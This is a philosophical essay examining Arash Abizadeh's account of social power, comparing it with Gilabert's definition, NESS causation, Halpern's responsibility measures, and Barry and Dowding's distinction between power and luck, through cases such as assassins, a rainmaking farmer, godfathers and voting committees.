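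Abizadeh applies the same reasoning to a fanatically devout tyrant whose sole objective is to carry out his religious adviser's directives. His subjects' well-being depends entirely on what he does, but he is completely indifferent to them and does not consider them when he acts, so every effect on them is a by-product. Abizadeh nonetheless holds that the tyrant exercises immense power in producing these effects, because he favours his own actions and their efficacy, and this helps explain why he acts. A high-ranking civil servant who cares only about correct procedure can exercise power over many lives in the same way, as can "disrupters" in industry who just want to muck around and see what happens.

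A package can also contain things the agent would rather do without. Abizadeh describes a lieutenant whose subordinates come to share his outlook. The lieutenant regrets this, because he would like to hear other opinions, but he favours the package as a whole and favours exercising power over his subordinates through his actions. Members of the upper classes may know that what they do helps perpetuate poverty and wish it didn't, but not enough to change their ways. In Abizadeh's view, they too exercise power in producing the effects they regret.

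The description of the prime minister is circular. Abizadeh says she favours it when her actions count as an exercise of power, so whether she exercises power depends partly on whether she favours exercising it. We could hardly use this to explain what exercising power is. The circularity disappears if we say only that she wants her own decisions, not somebody else's, to settle what happens. We can understand that wish, which is common among politicians, without already having a theory of power.

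### Regretted results

If people can exercise power in producing results they regret, the welcome test might not exclude anything, because nearly everyone who acts favours acting over not acting, and every result of an action belongs to some package of results.

The almsgiver is a useful test because he may know that he is taking a risk. Suppose that giving alms is worth 10 to him and that losing his wallet would cost him 100. He puts the chance of a robbery at 5 per cent and does not count an interrupted gift as worth any less. If he keeps his wallet in his pocket, he gets 0. The expected value of taking it out is:

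10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5

So he takes it out, and the thief robs him. The outcome is worth 10 − 100 = −90 to him, and he would much rather have walked on.

The almsgiver favoured taking the risk, but not the package of results that followed. If favouring the risk were enough, everyone who took a sensible risk would favour whatever went wrong, and the almsgiver would come close to exercising power in getting himself robbed. We should therefore ask whether he favours the actual results, taken together, over what would have happened if he had not acted. He does not, so the robbery fails the welcome test. The refusal the aspiring leader met also fails it, assuming she would rather have kept quiet than given an order that everybody rejected.

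The same question gives the expected answer about the mogul's imprisonment if he would have left the women alone had he known that he would go to prison for abusing them. But he might be unrepentant and willing to do the same again, even knowing that he would be imprisoned. Then he favours the abuse and imprisonment together over having refrained. If he also favours his own efficacy in producing that combined outcome, Abizadeh's conditions imply that he exercised power in bringing about his own imprisonment.

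If he spent a fortune on lawyers to avoid a conviction, then the women who testified and the court that sentenced him overcame his power. It would be wrong to call their success another exercise of that power just because he thinks going to prison was worth it.

Abizadeh can answer that the mogul does not favour his own efficacy in producing the imprisonment, because he wanted to be effective in dominating women, not in provoking a prosecution. This natural answer also covers an almsgiver so devout that he would give even if he knew a thief would rob him. The almsgiver favours giving and losing his wallet over not giving, but the efficacy he cares about is in helping the poor.

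If we read the condition this narrowly, however, the tyrant may fail it too. He wants to be effective in carrying out his adviser's directives, not in ruining or enriching his subjects, whom he never thinks about. Similarly, the civil servant wants to be effective in following procedure. To count the effects on other people's lives as exercises of power, we have to read the condition broadly, so that someone who wants his action to be effective thereby favours his efficacy in producing all its consequences. On that reading, the unrepentant mogul and the devout almsgiver pass as well.

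Another odd consequence of the broad reading is that a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint exercises power in bringing about its loss, when it is the robber who does so. The man counts as exercising power because he very much wants handing over the wallet to save his life, and he favours losing it and surviving over the alternatives open to him.

The narrow reading seems preferable, and we lose less by adopting it than Abizadeh's examples suggest. By the ex ante test, the tyrant has enormous power over his subjects even if he never thinks about them, because he could bring about their prosperity or their ruin if he came to favour it. We can still say that he has this power, that he uses his office for another purpose, and that his actions devastate people's lives. His indifference is just as culpable on this reading, and we give up only the claim that he exercises power in producing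 each effect.

The same applies to side effects that someone regrets. A factory owner who pollutes a river because filters are expensive has the power to keep it clean and chooses not to use it. We can blame her without saying that she accomplished the pollution, which she would gladly have avoided if filters were cheaper. Abizadeh may feel that this lets the owner off too lightly, since she knew what she was doing, but we can give her knowledge full weight as a reason to hold her responsible without treating the pollution as something she wanted.

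### Gilabert's definition

Another way to keep power tied to agency is to define it by what a person can control. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* begins with an objection to Forst, who holds that a kidnapper loses his power over his hostage when he kills her, because she no longer acts on reasons he gives her. Gilabert replies that a threat to kill someone works only if she believes you can carry it out, and that the ability to kill is itself a power. Dictators acquire rifles and prison cells partly to frighten people, but sometimes simply to get rid of opponents.

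He therefore wants a definition that covers physical force, power over things, and power over oneself, such as self-discipline. It should leave open how power works in a given society, so that people with different theories can argue about the facts while meaning the same thing by "power". But he also wants it to help us decide what people ought to do, so he ties it to the agency of those who hold power. He proposes that an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

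This definition does not mention preferences, but it usually agrees with the ex ante welcome test. If I can voluntarily determine whether a door is open, it will be open if I favour that and shut if I favour its being shut. The two also agree about what Mill could and could not do as a husband. The word "whether" makes Gilabert's definition two-way, much like the two-way reading of the welcome test, and it excludes the sunrise for the same reason.

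Gilabert treats the unintended effects of power as a separate topic to investigate, alongside others such as its resources and history. He does not require the power-holder's choices or intentions to be conscious. He could therefore count the deference on the film set as intended if the mogul unconsciously aimed at it. Otherwise, he would list it among the unintended effects of the mogul's power.

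When Gilabert applies his definition to relations between people, he says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to be or act in ways A *intends*. This is not quite the same as voluntary control, as the case of Bumbling Master shows once Master has learned how his actions affect Slave. If Abizadeh describes Master's intentions correctly, Master can then decide how Slave fares, but never by getting the result he intends when he acts. Gilabert's general definition correctly implies that Master has power over Slave, but the formula about intentions does not.

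The two definitions differ more seriously over the prime minister. A simpler case of the same kind is a governor who must choose between two drainage schemes before a storm. One will flood the villages to the east and the other the villages to the west, but nobody can tell which scheme will do which. She doesn't mind which villages flood, and she is glad that the choice is hers. She follows the prescribed procedure, and the eastern villages flood.

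Gilabert's definition implies that she had no power with respect to whether the eastern villages flooded. She could determine which scheme went ahead, but she could not use this to determine where the flood went, because she didn't know where the scheme would send the water. Abizadeh's reasoning about packages implies that, on the broad reading, she exercised power in flooding the east, because she favoured the whole set of consequences and her own efficacy in producing them.

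Abizadeh's own ex ante test supports Gilabert. If the governor had favoured a flood in the east, she would have had to guess, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If she had favoured a flood in the west, the chance of an eastern flood would also have been 50 per cent. Her preference therefore makes no difference to the chance of an eastern flood (0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so the broad reading implies that she exercised a power she didn't have.

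Abizadeh could reply that the governor's power was over the package, not over the eastern flood alone. Gilabert can agree with this much, because he follows the economist Amartya Sen in allowing an outcome to include the process that leads to it. The governor could ensure that her own decision settled which villages flooded, but she could not ensure that the eastern ones would flood.

For someone living in the east, the difference is practical. Before the storm, he might have considered petitioning the governor to spare his village. On Gilabert's definition, he would have been wasting his time, since she could not have spared it however much she wanted to. He could usefully have asked for a survey of where each scheme would send the water. With the results, she would have had the power to decide which villages to flood, and he would have had a reason to try to influence her.

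## Power without acting and without causing

The governor has to choose a scheme before any village floods. Abizadeh thinks that people can also wield power without doing anything, and over outcomes they do not help to cause. Either can happen without the other. A farmer may take steps to secure something that nature then provides, in which case he acts but does not cause the outcome. Other people may act on a gangster's wishes while he sits at home, so he can help cause an outcome without doing anything.

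Power is agential if it works through the agent's intentional actions and elicitory if it works without them. It is causal if the agent's actions or preferences help to cause the outcome, and noncausal if they do not. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of power.

| | The agent helps to cause the outcome | The agent does not help to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Agential power | Three men push a car over a cliff when any two could have done it | A farmer stands by with a rainmaking machine, and it rains anyway |
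| Elicitory power | A godfather's henchmen kill a police officer because they know what he would want | The henchmen act on the wishes of the godfather's son, but would otherwise have acted on the godfather's |

### Three men and a car

Abizadeh's simplest case is an assassin who alone can reach her victim's hiding place. He dies if she shoots and otherwise lives to old age. Her action is both necessary and sufficient for his death, so she clearly exercised power.

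The case of the three assassins at the cliff, who push a car with their victim in the boot, is harder to describe. No single push was necessary or sufficient, because any two of the men could have moved the car but none could have moved it alone.

To explain how each man still helped to cause the death, Abizadeh uses the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from tort law, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An event passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome and would not be sufficient without that event. The last requirement excludes irrelevant facts. Fumerton and Kress (2001) point out in *Causation and the Law* that a sufficient set remains sufficient whatever we add to it, so belonging to one is not enough to show that something was a cause.

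Call the men A, B and C. The pairs AB, AC and BC are each sufficient. A is a necessary element of AB and AC, because neither B nor C could have moved the car alone, and being necessary to one such pair is enough to pass the NESS test. His push was not necessary for the death, because BC is sufficient without him, which is why Abizadeh calls it a partial cause. A has this power with others, which fits Abizadeh's general formula for social power, quoted by Kolodny (2023) in *Partners and Patients* as a capacity to effect outcomes "with the assistance of" other agents.

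Some people will doubt that each man is a cause. Lewis says in *Causation As Influence* that when several potential causes are exactly on a par, it may be unclear whether to call each of them a cause or none of them, though we can still say that they caused the effect together. He sets such cases aside as useless for testing theories of causation. But this doubt does little to help someone who thinks that power requires causation. If no single assassin caused the death, she has to say either that none of them exercised power in killing the man or that people can exercise power without individually causing anything. She would do better to accept that each push was a partial cause.

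Halpern and Chockler developed a measure of how large a part each person plays in an outcome, which Halpern (2014) describes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on what he did. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes have to change before any of the remaining six is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of 1. At the cliff, only one other man has to stop pushing before A's push decides whether the car falls, so A's degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

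This is lower than A's share of the sufficient pairs, which is two thirds, and the two measures also differ for larger groups. Suppose five men push and any two would be enough. There are ten pairs, and each man belongs to four of them, so his share is two fifths. On Halpern's measure, three of the other four would have to stop before his push mattered, so his degree is 1/4. Abizadeh does not commit to a formula. Either figure might partly reflect how much power each man had, but neither is a plausible measure of guilt, since a murderer does not become less guilty by bringing more accomplices.

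### Causes that arrive too late

The NESS test has a well-known difficulty with pre-empted causes, which would have produced an effect if something else had not done so first. In one of Halpern's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Plainly, David killed her and Claire did not. Yet the poisoning passes the NESS test, because the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone would not be.

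Wright denied this. He said that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was "alive when the poison took effect", and she wasn't. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the original set any less sufficient. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she ends up dead, because either the poison kills her or she is already dead when it takes effect.

Fumerton and Kress make the same objection using another of Wright's examples. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port. A second bridge has also collapsed further upstream. The ship never got that far, so the second collapse did not delay it. But given the second collapse, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route, the laws of nature guarantee that the ship will not arrive on time.

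They conclude that "sufficient" can mean two things. Conditions are lawfully sufficient for an outcome if, together with the laws of nature, they guarantee it. They are causally sufficient if they also produce it. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a five-foot shadow might let us work out how tall a flagpole is, but it does not make the flagpole that tall. Reading the NESS test in terms of causal sufficiency excludes the poison and the second bridge, but it also uses the notion of causation to define causation.

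Halpern tried to repair the test in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). He requires a stronger kind of sufficiency, and a description of the case that includes some fact that depends on which potential cause produced the outcome. For Pamela, this could be whether she was alive when the poison took effect. Wright has continued to defend his own account in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011) and *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* (2024). In the later paper, he criticises Michael Moore for holding that we simply recognise causation when we see it.

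Abizadeh lets readers choose how to repair the NESS test, because he has a use for the unrepaired version. Suppose many people want a sleeping man dead before sunrise, but nobody can tell by looking at him whether he is still alive. Assassin A resolves to shoot him at 3 a.m. no matter what. Assassin B shoots him dead at 2.30. At 3 a.m., A shoots him, not realising that he is already dead. She did not cause his death, but her action was sufficient to ensure that he would be dead by sunrise. On Abizadeh's view, passing the NESS test is enough for her to have effected that outcome, but to have caused it she would have to pass a further test.

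Abizadeh accepts the natural objection that A cannot have ensured that *she* would kill the man. He says that she failed if she wanted to kill him herself, but that if she only wanted him dead, she got what she wanted and had made sure of getting it.

For this to work, "sufficient" has to mean lawfully sufficient, but that reading counts too many things as exercises of power. Suppose another enemy of the dead man fires into his coffin a week later, in case he is still alive. Her shot is sufficient to ensure that he is dead by the end of the funeral, but it would be bizarre to say that she exercised power in bringing about his death. The difference seems to be that A made the death certain while the man was still alive. Abizadeh does not say that the guarantee must be in place before the outcome occurs, but his cases fit this condition and he would do well to adopt it.

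### The farmer on a wet day

When the farmer leaves her rainmaking machine idle because it is raining anyway, she is standing by to intervene if necessary, which Abizadeh calls "invigilating" the outcome.

Abizadeh argues that the farmer exercised power, despite the objection that she did nothing, because she acted on a conditional intention. Her plan was to switch the machine on if it didn't rain and leave it off if it did. Similarly, a backup assassin who holds his fire after his rival succeeds is carrying out his own plan. This argument applies only if the farmer has a plan. If she had given no thought to the weather, she would still have had the power to make it rain, but she would not have exercised it.

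Even with a plan, it is a strain to say that the rain came about "by way of" her intentional actions, since it fell from clouds she had nothing to do with. We can use the NESS test to explain what Abizadeh must mean. A working machine and her plan to use it if necessary are together sufficient for rain today, because either it will rain naturally or she will make it rain. Without the plan, the machine does not guarantee rain. So her plan is a necessary element of a sufficient set, although it did not cause the rain.

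The two-way reading of the welcome test is a more serious problem, because the farmer could not have had a dry day today. Abizadeh appeals to the context in general to help with such cases. He does so when discussing elicitory power, whereas the farmer's power is agential, but he holds that the welcome test applies to both kinds of power.

The appeal shows that the farmer has a power that someone who merely hopes for rain lacks, but not that she could have ensured rain today. Suppose mice chewed through the machine's cable overnight and she hasn't noticed. The machine has worked on every dry day for years and will work again once she repairs it, so rain still generally varies with her preferences. But if the clouds had stayed away today, she would have had no rain. The general context is the same whether or not the cable is intact, so we cannot infer from it whether her plan guaranteed rain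 today.

To find that out, we have to consider what would have happened today without the clouds. This suggests a better requirement, which Abizadeh does not propose. First, as things actually are, the agent must get the outcome if she favours it. Second, if we remove the cause that got there first and change nothing else about the day, the outcome must depend on her preference in both directions. The farmer with a working machine passes, and the one with the chewed cable fails. Someone who merely watches the sunrise also fails, because without its causes there would be no sunrise whatever she preferred. With this requirement, we also don't have to decide which other days belong to the context.

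If power is the ability to change outcomes, as Barry holds, today's rain is just luck for the farmer. Whether this disagreement with Abizadeh matters in practice depends on what people know. A neighbour who has seen the forecast and wants a dry day for a wedding would gain nothing by winning the farmer over. But when nobody yet knows whether it will rain, a neighbour whose crops are dying has good reason to stay friendly with her.

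By the evening, her support has turned out to be unnecessary, like insurance on a house that didn't burn down. People are right to value insurance they never use, so it makes sense to say that she had the power to ensure rain. It is less clear that she exercised this power by leaving her machine in the barn, and we can explain why she was worth befriending without claiming that she did.

### Why the henchmen serve

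Unlike the farmer, the godfather has no plan, because he does not know about the police officer whom his henchmen kill on his behalf. Abizadeh points out that a boss may prefer this arrangement because it saves him effort and lets him deny everything. Abizadeh also describes several versions of the case, in which the henchmen serve for different reasons.

The vengeful godfather's men fear that he might kill them for incompetence or disloyalty if they let the officer live. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions", meaning that people adjust their behaviour to how they expect a powerful person to react.

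The figurehead cannot punish anyone, and his men know it. They serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell. To survive, they need to coordinate, and following his wishes lets them do so even if they don't think much of his judgement. Their motive presumably limits what he can obtain, though Abizadeh does not discuss this. They would hardly follow him if he wanted to surrender to the rival gangs.

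The old godfather has no rivals left, but he is bedridden and could not take revenge on anybody. His men have served him for so long that they cannot imagine any other purpose in life, and they will do anything he wants except punish one another. Abizadeh compares him to a charismatic prophet whose admirers fulfil her wishes before she is conscious of them, simply because they enjoy serving her. Neither his men nor her admirers act out of fear of what will happen if they don't.

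Devotion like this may seem too fragile to count as a source of power. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, describes a boss who can make her staff work overtime because they are afraid she will fire them. Her dismissals take effect only because everyone else in the company is so fond of her that they can't bear to see her sad. Menge accepts that she has an ability to affect what her staff do. But he denies that it is a stable capacity that could help explain how bosses in general control their employees, because it would disappear if she became less lovable.

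The old godfather's position is just as peculiar, and it would be a poor basis for a theory of organised crime. This does not show that he lacks power. Menge is asking whether power can explain many different social situations, whereas a police officer in the godfather's city wants to know what will happen if this old man comes to favour the officer's death. Still, the godfather has power only if his men's devotion is reasonably steady. Menge says that we shouldn't attribute power to a boss whose employees work late only when they are in a generous mood, and the same applies to a godfather whose men serve him only when they feel like it.

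### Is this only hypothetical action?

Someone who believes that power always works through actions can look for an action behind the godfather's success. Dowding, for example, points to reputation. The henchmen fear the vengeful godfather because of what he did to others in the past, so perhaps the officer's death is a late result of those acts. Abizadeh answers that the godfather's past actions built a structure from which he now benefits without acting. A reputation also need not come from one's own past, since people may expect someone to react in a certain way just because of his position.

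Abizadeh's vengeful godfather is disposed to take revenge but has never thought about what he would do if his men let him down. Abizadeh concedes that if the godfather had a standing intention to punish any failure, he would be an invigilator, like the farmer, and his power would be agential.

The philosopher David Estlund suggested a more general objection. The vengeful godfather gets his way because of what he *would* do if his men betrayed him, so instead of inventing elicitory power, we could extend agential power to cover actions that the agent would take if necessary. Abizadeh replies that the godfather would have just as much power if he were unable or unwilling to take revenge, as long as his men believed otherwise. Abizadeh adds that the suggestion does not cover the figurehead or the old godfather, whose men are not afraid of what he might do.

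The second reply is too quick, because a godfather whose men fail to guess his wishes can tell them what he wants as well as take revenge. The old man can give orders from his bed, and men who live to serve him would obey. The figurehead's men need his wishes in order to coordinate, so they would presumably listen if he announced them. Estlund's suggestion therefore covers both cases, if we count the orders that the old man and the figurehead would have given.

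Abizadeh's argument needs a godfather who can't give orders. Suppose he has had a stroke and can neither speak nor move. His men describe their plans at his bedside and can tell from an involuntary change in his face whether he is pleased. They kill when he favours a killing and hold back when he doesn't. No action is available to him, even hypothetically, yet what happens in the city still depends on what he wants. Gilabert would have to say that the godfather has no power, because he can't voluntarily determine anything, but the officer whose life depends on the godfather's mood would be foolish to agree.

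Abizadeh also argues from imitation. He imagines a society in which people notice how light-skinned people wish to be treated and treat them that way. A man with darker skin buys lightening cream to get the same treatment, and it works. The man has exercised agential power, since he used the cream for this purpose. But he was copying something that light-skinned people already had, so it would be odd to credit him with power and deny it to them.

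Imitation alone does not prove that the people being imitated have power. A woman who moves to a sunny country uses her power to get better weather, but the people born there have no power over the sun. The light-skinned people in Abizadeh's example do have power, because others would treat them differently if they wished it. The argument therefore depends on outcomes varying with their preferences, as the welcome test requires, and the cream only makes this easier to see.

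### The godfather and his son

If wishes can have effects without actions, and the farmer can ensure rain without causing it, Abizadeh sees no reason why someone couldn't ensure an outcome simply by wishing for it, without causing it. In his example, the godfather's son always wants the same things as his father, but the henchmen find the son's wishes easier to work out. They think there is no time to work out what the father wants, so they act on the son's wishes and kill the officer. If the son had not wanted the officer dead, they would have worked out the father's wishes later and killed the officer anyway. The son's preference therefore caused the death, pre-empting the father's preference, which was a backup.

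The father is in the same position as the farmer on a wet day. His preference guaranteed that the officer would die, but if he alone had changed his mind, the henchmen would still have followed the son and the officer would still have died. So the father had the power to ensure the death but no power to prevent it, unless we suppose that the son would have changed his mind too.

This kind of power still resembles the other three, because the father's preference would have caused the death if the son's had not. Abizadeh also attributes elicitory power to people whose preferences are not even backup causes, such as a business owner who cannot relocate but enjoys low taxes because other owners might leave.

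### Answering for what one favours

Theorists who hold that people are responsible only for what they voluntarily control, and that power implies responsibility, will say the godfather had no power over the officer's death, because he did nothing about it.

Abizadeh's reply, that we also blame people for attitudes they did not choose, depends on what control involves. He accepts that responsible people must be able to recognise and respond to reasons, and that they must control what we blame them for. But he thinks people control an attitude, in the sense that responsibility requires, if it responds to their own judgements. A defender of voluntary control could say that when we resent people's contempt, we are blaming them for the past choices that made them contemptuous. Sometimes we are, but Abizadeh points out that we often resent the attitude itself, however they acquired it.

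This is a good defence of blaming the godfather for wanting the officer dead, but it does not show that he is responsible for the death. A pensioner across the street may want the officer dead just as much, and if we judge only their attitudes, the two men are equally bad. To hold the godfather responsible for the death, Abizadeh also needs the premise that people who are responsible for a preference are responsible for what it brings about. That premise is not outlandish, since his opponents accept a similar one about choices and their consequences, but it does not follow from the fact that people can be blamed for their attitudes.

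His opponents can also blame most godfathers without it. A boss who knows that his men act on his unspoken wishes could forbid them to kill, but chooses not to. We have to decide between the two views of control only when someone can't call off his helpers, like the man who has had a stroke. A less fanciful example is a man whose colleagues defer to him so smoothly that he never notices. We may think less of him for wanting deference, but it is much less obvious that he should be held responsible for every meeting in which he got it.

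We can blame pre-empted agents, too, without first deciding whether they exercised power. Halpern distinguishes responsibility from blame, which he measures by a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what she knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle is loaded, but none of them knows which, only one is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose that the assassin who shot a corpse at 3 a.m. thought that nobody else would kill the man before sunrise, and that there was an 80 per cent chance he was still alive. Her degree of responsibility for his death is zero, but her degree of blame is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8.

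Abizadeh limits each kind of blame according to the demands that come with it. Resentment and indignation, unlike mere anger or disdain, are responses to someone's failure to do what he owed others. They come with demands for a justification, an apology, compensation or steps to prevent a repetition. Abizadeh suggests that when someone's preferences caused the outcome without his acting, all these demands may be appropriate, as may social sanctions, but not punishment by the state.

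People who could not have prevented an outcome alone may have an excuse, and we may not be able to demand that they prevent it in future. This is plausible for one business owner among hundreds. But an assassin at the cliff has no excuse, even if the other two would have succeeded without him.

Abizadeh says that whether pre-empted agents owe compensation depends on our view of moral luck, that is, on whether we think people's accountability can depend on matters outside their control. The assassins who fired at 2.30 and 3 a.m. both meant to kill the man, and only the timing determined which of them did. If we think such luck should make no difference, we may demand compensation from both.

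Abizadeh is most lenient towards people who have noncausal power solely because others share their preferences. Even if we should not resent them, he thinks we might still ask them to help prevent the outcome in future, and perhaps criticise them in milder ways. This seems fair to the immobile business owner. But it also means assigning blame gives us little reason to call what he has power. Any reason to call it power and not luck has to come from the other two purposes that Abizadeh takes from Morriss, which are deciding whom it would be useful to influence and judging how a society distributes power.

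## Power or luck: the dispute with Barry and Dowding

The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying increases that probability. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a council will build a playground if a resident does nothing, and a 75 per cent chance if she campaigns for it. Her luck is 0.4 and her decisiveness is 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. The two add up to her chance of success if she campaigns.

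The campaigner's decisiveness depends on what other people want. If every councillor already favoured the playground, her luck would be 1 and campaigning would add nothing, though she would be just as good a campaigner. Barry therefore measured power by how much opposition someone can overcome. She has more power if she would remain decisive under more of the ways other people's preferences could be set against her. Lukes and LaDawn Haglund illustrate the difference between luck and power with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests are usually closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will get the outcomes it wants more often. On Barry's view, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

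Abizadeh denies that power has to overcome resistance. But he agrees that being pleased with an outcome is not enough to have power over it, so he still has to answer Barry's question about what would have happened anyway.

### Dowding's systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding turned Barry's distinction into a theory of who gets what in politics. He defines outcome power as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about, and social power as the ability to do this by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. Both depend on the actor's resources. In an interview with Boag for *New Philosopher*, Dowding lists these resources as information, authority, reputation, threats and offers, and the ability to change everyone's incentives at once, as a government does when it taxes salt.

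People with few resources can still do well. Dowding was struck by the success of British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2 per cent of voters and did not live mainly in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments tended to do what they wanted. One explanation was that farming mattered strategically, so governments had their own reasons for policies that farmers liked. Dowding concluded that the farmers were lucky to share the government's interests.

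Dowding calls luck systematic when it belongs to a position in society, so that whoever holds the position tends to get what they want without acting. Capitalists are his main example. Governments that have to win the next election will not risk moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists seldom need to defend themselves. He adds that politicians may also fear that businessmen would intervene. To test whether capitalists are powerful as well as lucky, he would look at what happens when someone challenges their interests. If they are only lucky, they will be unable to respond.

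The welcome test uses a slightly different criterion, which is whether the farmers would still have got what they wanted if their preferences had changed. They had power if the government would have gone along with whatever they wanted, however few resources they had. But if the government supported farming to secure the food supply, it would have refused them smaller harvests and higher prices if they had come to prefer those, and the farmers were merely lucky.

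Dowding also revised Barry's measure so that an actor's power stays the same when other people change their minds. He considers all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what the other actors prefer, and defines the actor's power as the probability, across those worlds, that he gets what he wants if he acts. This definition attributes power to people whose actions make no difference. If a man wants the sun to rise and waves at the horizon every morning, he gets what he wants in all of these worlds, because nobody's preferences affect the sun. Dowding needs to subtract the probability that the actor would get what he wants without acting, as Barry does when he measures decisiveness.

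### Is luck an explanation?

Lukes and Haglund object that luck means either chance or fortune, and that neither explains why the same people keep doing well. If outcomes match a group's interests year after year, something must be producing the match, and this may include the group members' past use of power. They point out that Scandinavian countries with a social democratic history distribute income differently from other capitalist countries. How much capitalists get therefore depends partly on political choices, which we overlook if we attribute their gains simply to the good luck of being a capitalist.

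Lukes and Haglund have a similar complaint about how Dowding treats the powerless. He warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people lack power, others must be stopping them. A group may fail to organise because of its own characteristics, even if it has no opponent. Lukes and Haglund accept this, but they think powerful people often create the difficulty or make it worse. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because employers face only mild penalties for breaking the law and can hold out longer in a dispute. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining with black workers against mining companies, which helped the companies whether or not they had planned it.

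In an interview with Boag, Dowding replies to a passage from this article. He denies that luck is just chance, since most people would think someone who wins $1 million at odds of 1,000 to 1 luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at odds of 10 million to 1. He agrees that power and privilege reproduce themselves, but wants to know whether anyone is acting to reproduce them, because the remedy depends on the answer. For example, a reformer could restrict lobbying if financiers keep taxes low by telephoning ministers, but this would achieve nothing if taxes stay low without any calls.

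This is a good reason to find out who is acting, but financiers who never telephone the ministers could be either lucky or powerful. The ministers might leave taxes alone because they agree with the financiers, or because they fear what the financiers would do. We can tell these explanations apart only by asking what would happen if the ministers or the financiers wanted something different.

### Three voters

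Luck and power can differ even when everyone has one vote. Ann, Bill and Carol form a committee that decides by majority. If each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, there are eight equally likely combinations of votes. Ann casts the deciding vote in the four where Bill and Carol disagree. She loses only in the two where both vote against her, so she is on the winning side in six. The same is true of Bill and Carol.

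Ann's luck in Barry's sense depends on what would happen if she stayed at home. Suppose a coin toss settles any tie. Bill and Carol would both vote as she wanted a quarter of the time. They would tie half the time, and she would win half of those ties, which adds another quarter. Her luck is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If she votes, her chance of success is 6/8 = 3/4, so her decisiveness in Barry's sense is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. This is lower than her chance of casting the deciding vote because half of the ties would have gone her way without her vote.

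Now suppose that Bill and Carol always vote the same way, so they always win. Ann never casts the deciding vote, but she still wins half the time, when the other two happen to agree with her.

| | Everyone votes independently | Ann, when Bill and Carol always agree | Bill or Carol, when they always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of casting the deciding vote | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance of winning by voting | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
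| Chance of winning without voting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The last column assumes that Carol would vote the same way even if Bill changed his vote or stayed at home. Bill's vote then decides the outcome whenever Ann and Carol disagree.

On Dowding's definition, Ann has as much power as before, because we have to consider every combination of preferences Bill and Carol might have. If the combinations are equally likely, she would win in three out of four by voting, and so would each of the others. Dowding told Boag that people who are always in the majority are lucky to share preferences with so many others, but have no more voting power as individuals than people who always lose. He allows that the majority may be powerful as a group.

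This is the right answer for someone writing the committee's rules, since the rules treat all three members alike. A lobbyist with an interest in the next meeting should take a different view, because he has no reason to lobby Ann while Bill and Carol vote together.

### The power of numbers

In *The Power of Numbers* (2021), Abizadeh argued that people in Ann's position lack power as well as luck. Suppose that on many issues, a majority would support whichever side a voter supports. Abizadeh holds that this voter has more power than someone who cannot count on such agreement, even if the voter has no influence over the rest of the majority. The voter need not be decisive, because Abizadeh counts partial contributions, as he does for the men at the cliff.

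*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny 2023) tests this claim on a society of 2,000,001 white and 1,000,000 black voters that holds regular referendums on white supremacy. Every white voter votes yes and every black voter votes no, so no single vote is ever decisive. A white voter who votes yes contributes to the result along with 2,000,000 others. If a black voter voted yes, she would contribute along with 2,000,001 others, so her contribution would be almost exactly as large. A no vote from either would achieve nothing. Individually, then, a white voter and a black voter seem to have practically the same power.

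This reasoning assumes that if one person voted differently, everyone else would vote as before. To find an inequality, Abizadeh has to suppose that if a white voter had voted no, the other white voters would have too. Since nobody influences anyone else's vote, they would have done so only if whatever changed his mind had also changed theirs. We would then be backtracking from his vote to its cause, as we would if we credited the tenant with power over his rent.

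Ingham and Kolodny think such backtracking has no place in an account of power. In one of their examples, Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Backtracking would let us reason that if he had not prayed, it would have been because the forecast was dry, so it would probably have stayed dry, and therefore Jones can make it rain. In another example, a boss threatens to fire any worker who votes for a union, and nobody does. If one worker had voted for it, perhaps that would have been because the boss had never made the threat, in which case the others would have voted for it too and it would have passed. It would be absurd to tell that worker that she therefore had the power, with the others, to bring in the union.

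They add that backtracking may not even help Abizadeh. A white voter might have voted no because a colleague had talked to him about racial justice and changed his mind. The other white voters would not have heard the conversation and would still have voted yes.

Backtracking would also give too many people grounds to complain about how much power they have. Abizadeh does not want a democracy to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks merely for always being outvoted, so he defines persistent minorities by features such as language, ethnicity or class, which lead people to share preferences. Ingham and Kolodny imagine a million voters who follow the Bolshevik leadership's instructions and 2,000,001 who always vote against whatever the leaders recommend. We could say that if a follower had voted differently, it would have been because the leaders had changed their instructions. The majority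 would then have switched sides too, and the follower would still have lost. If backtracking shows that black voters have less power, it also shows that the Bolsheviks do.

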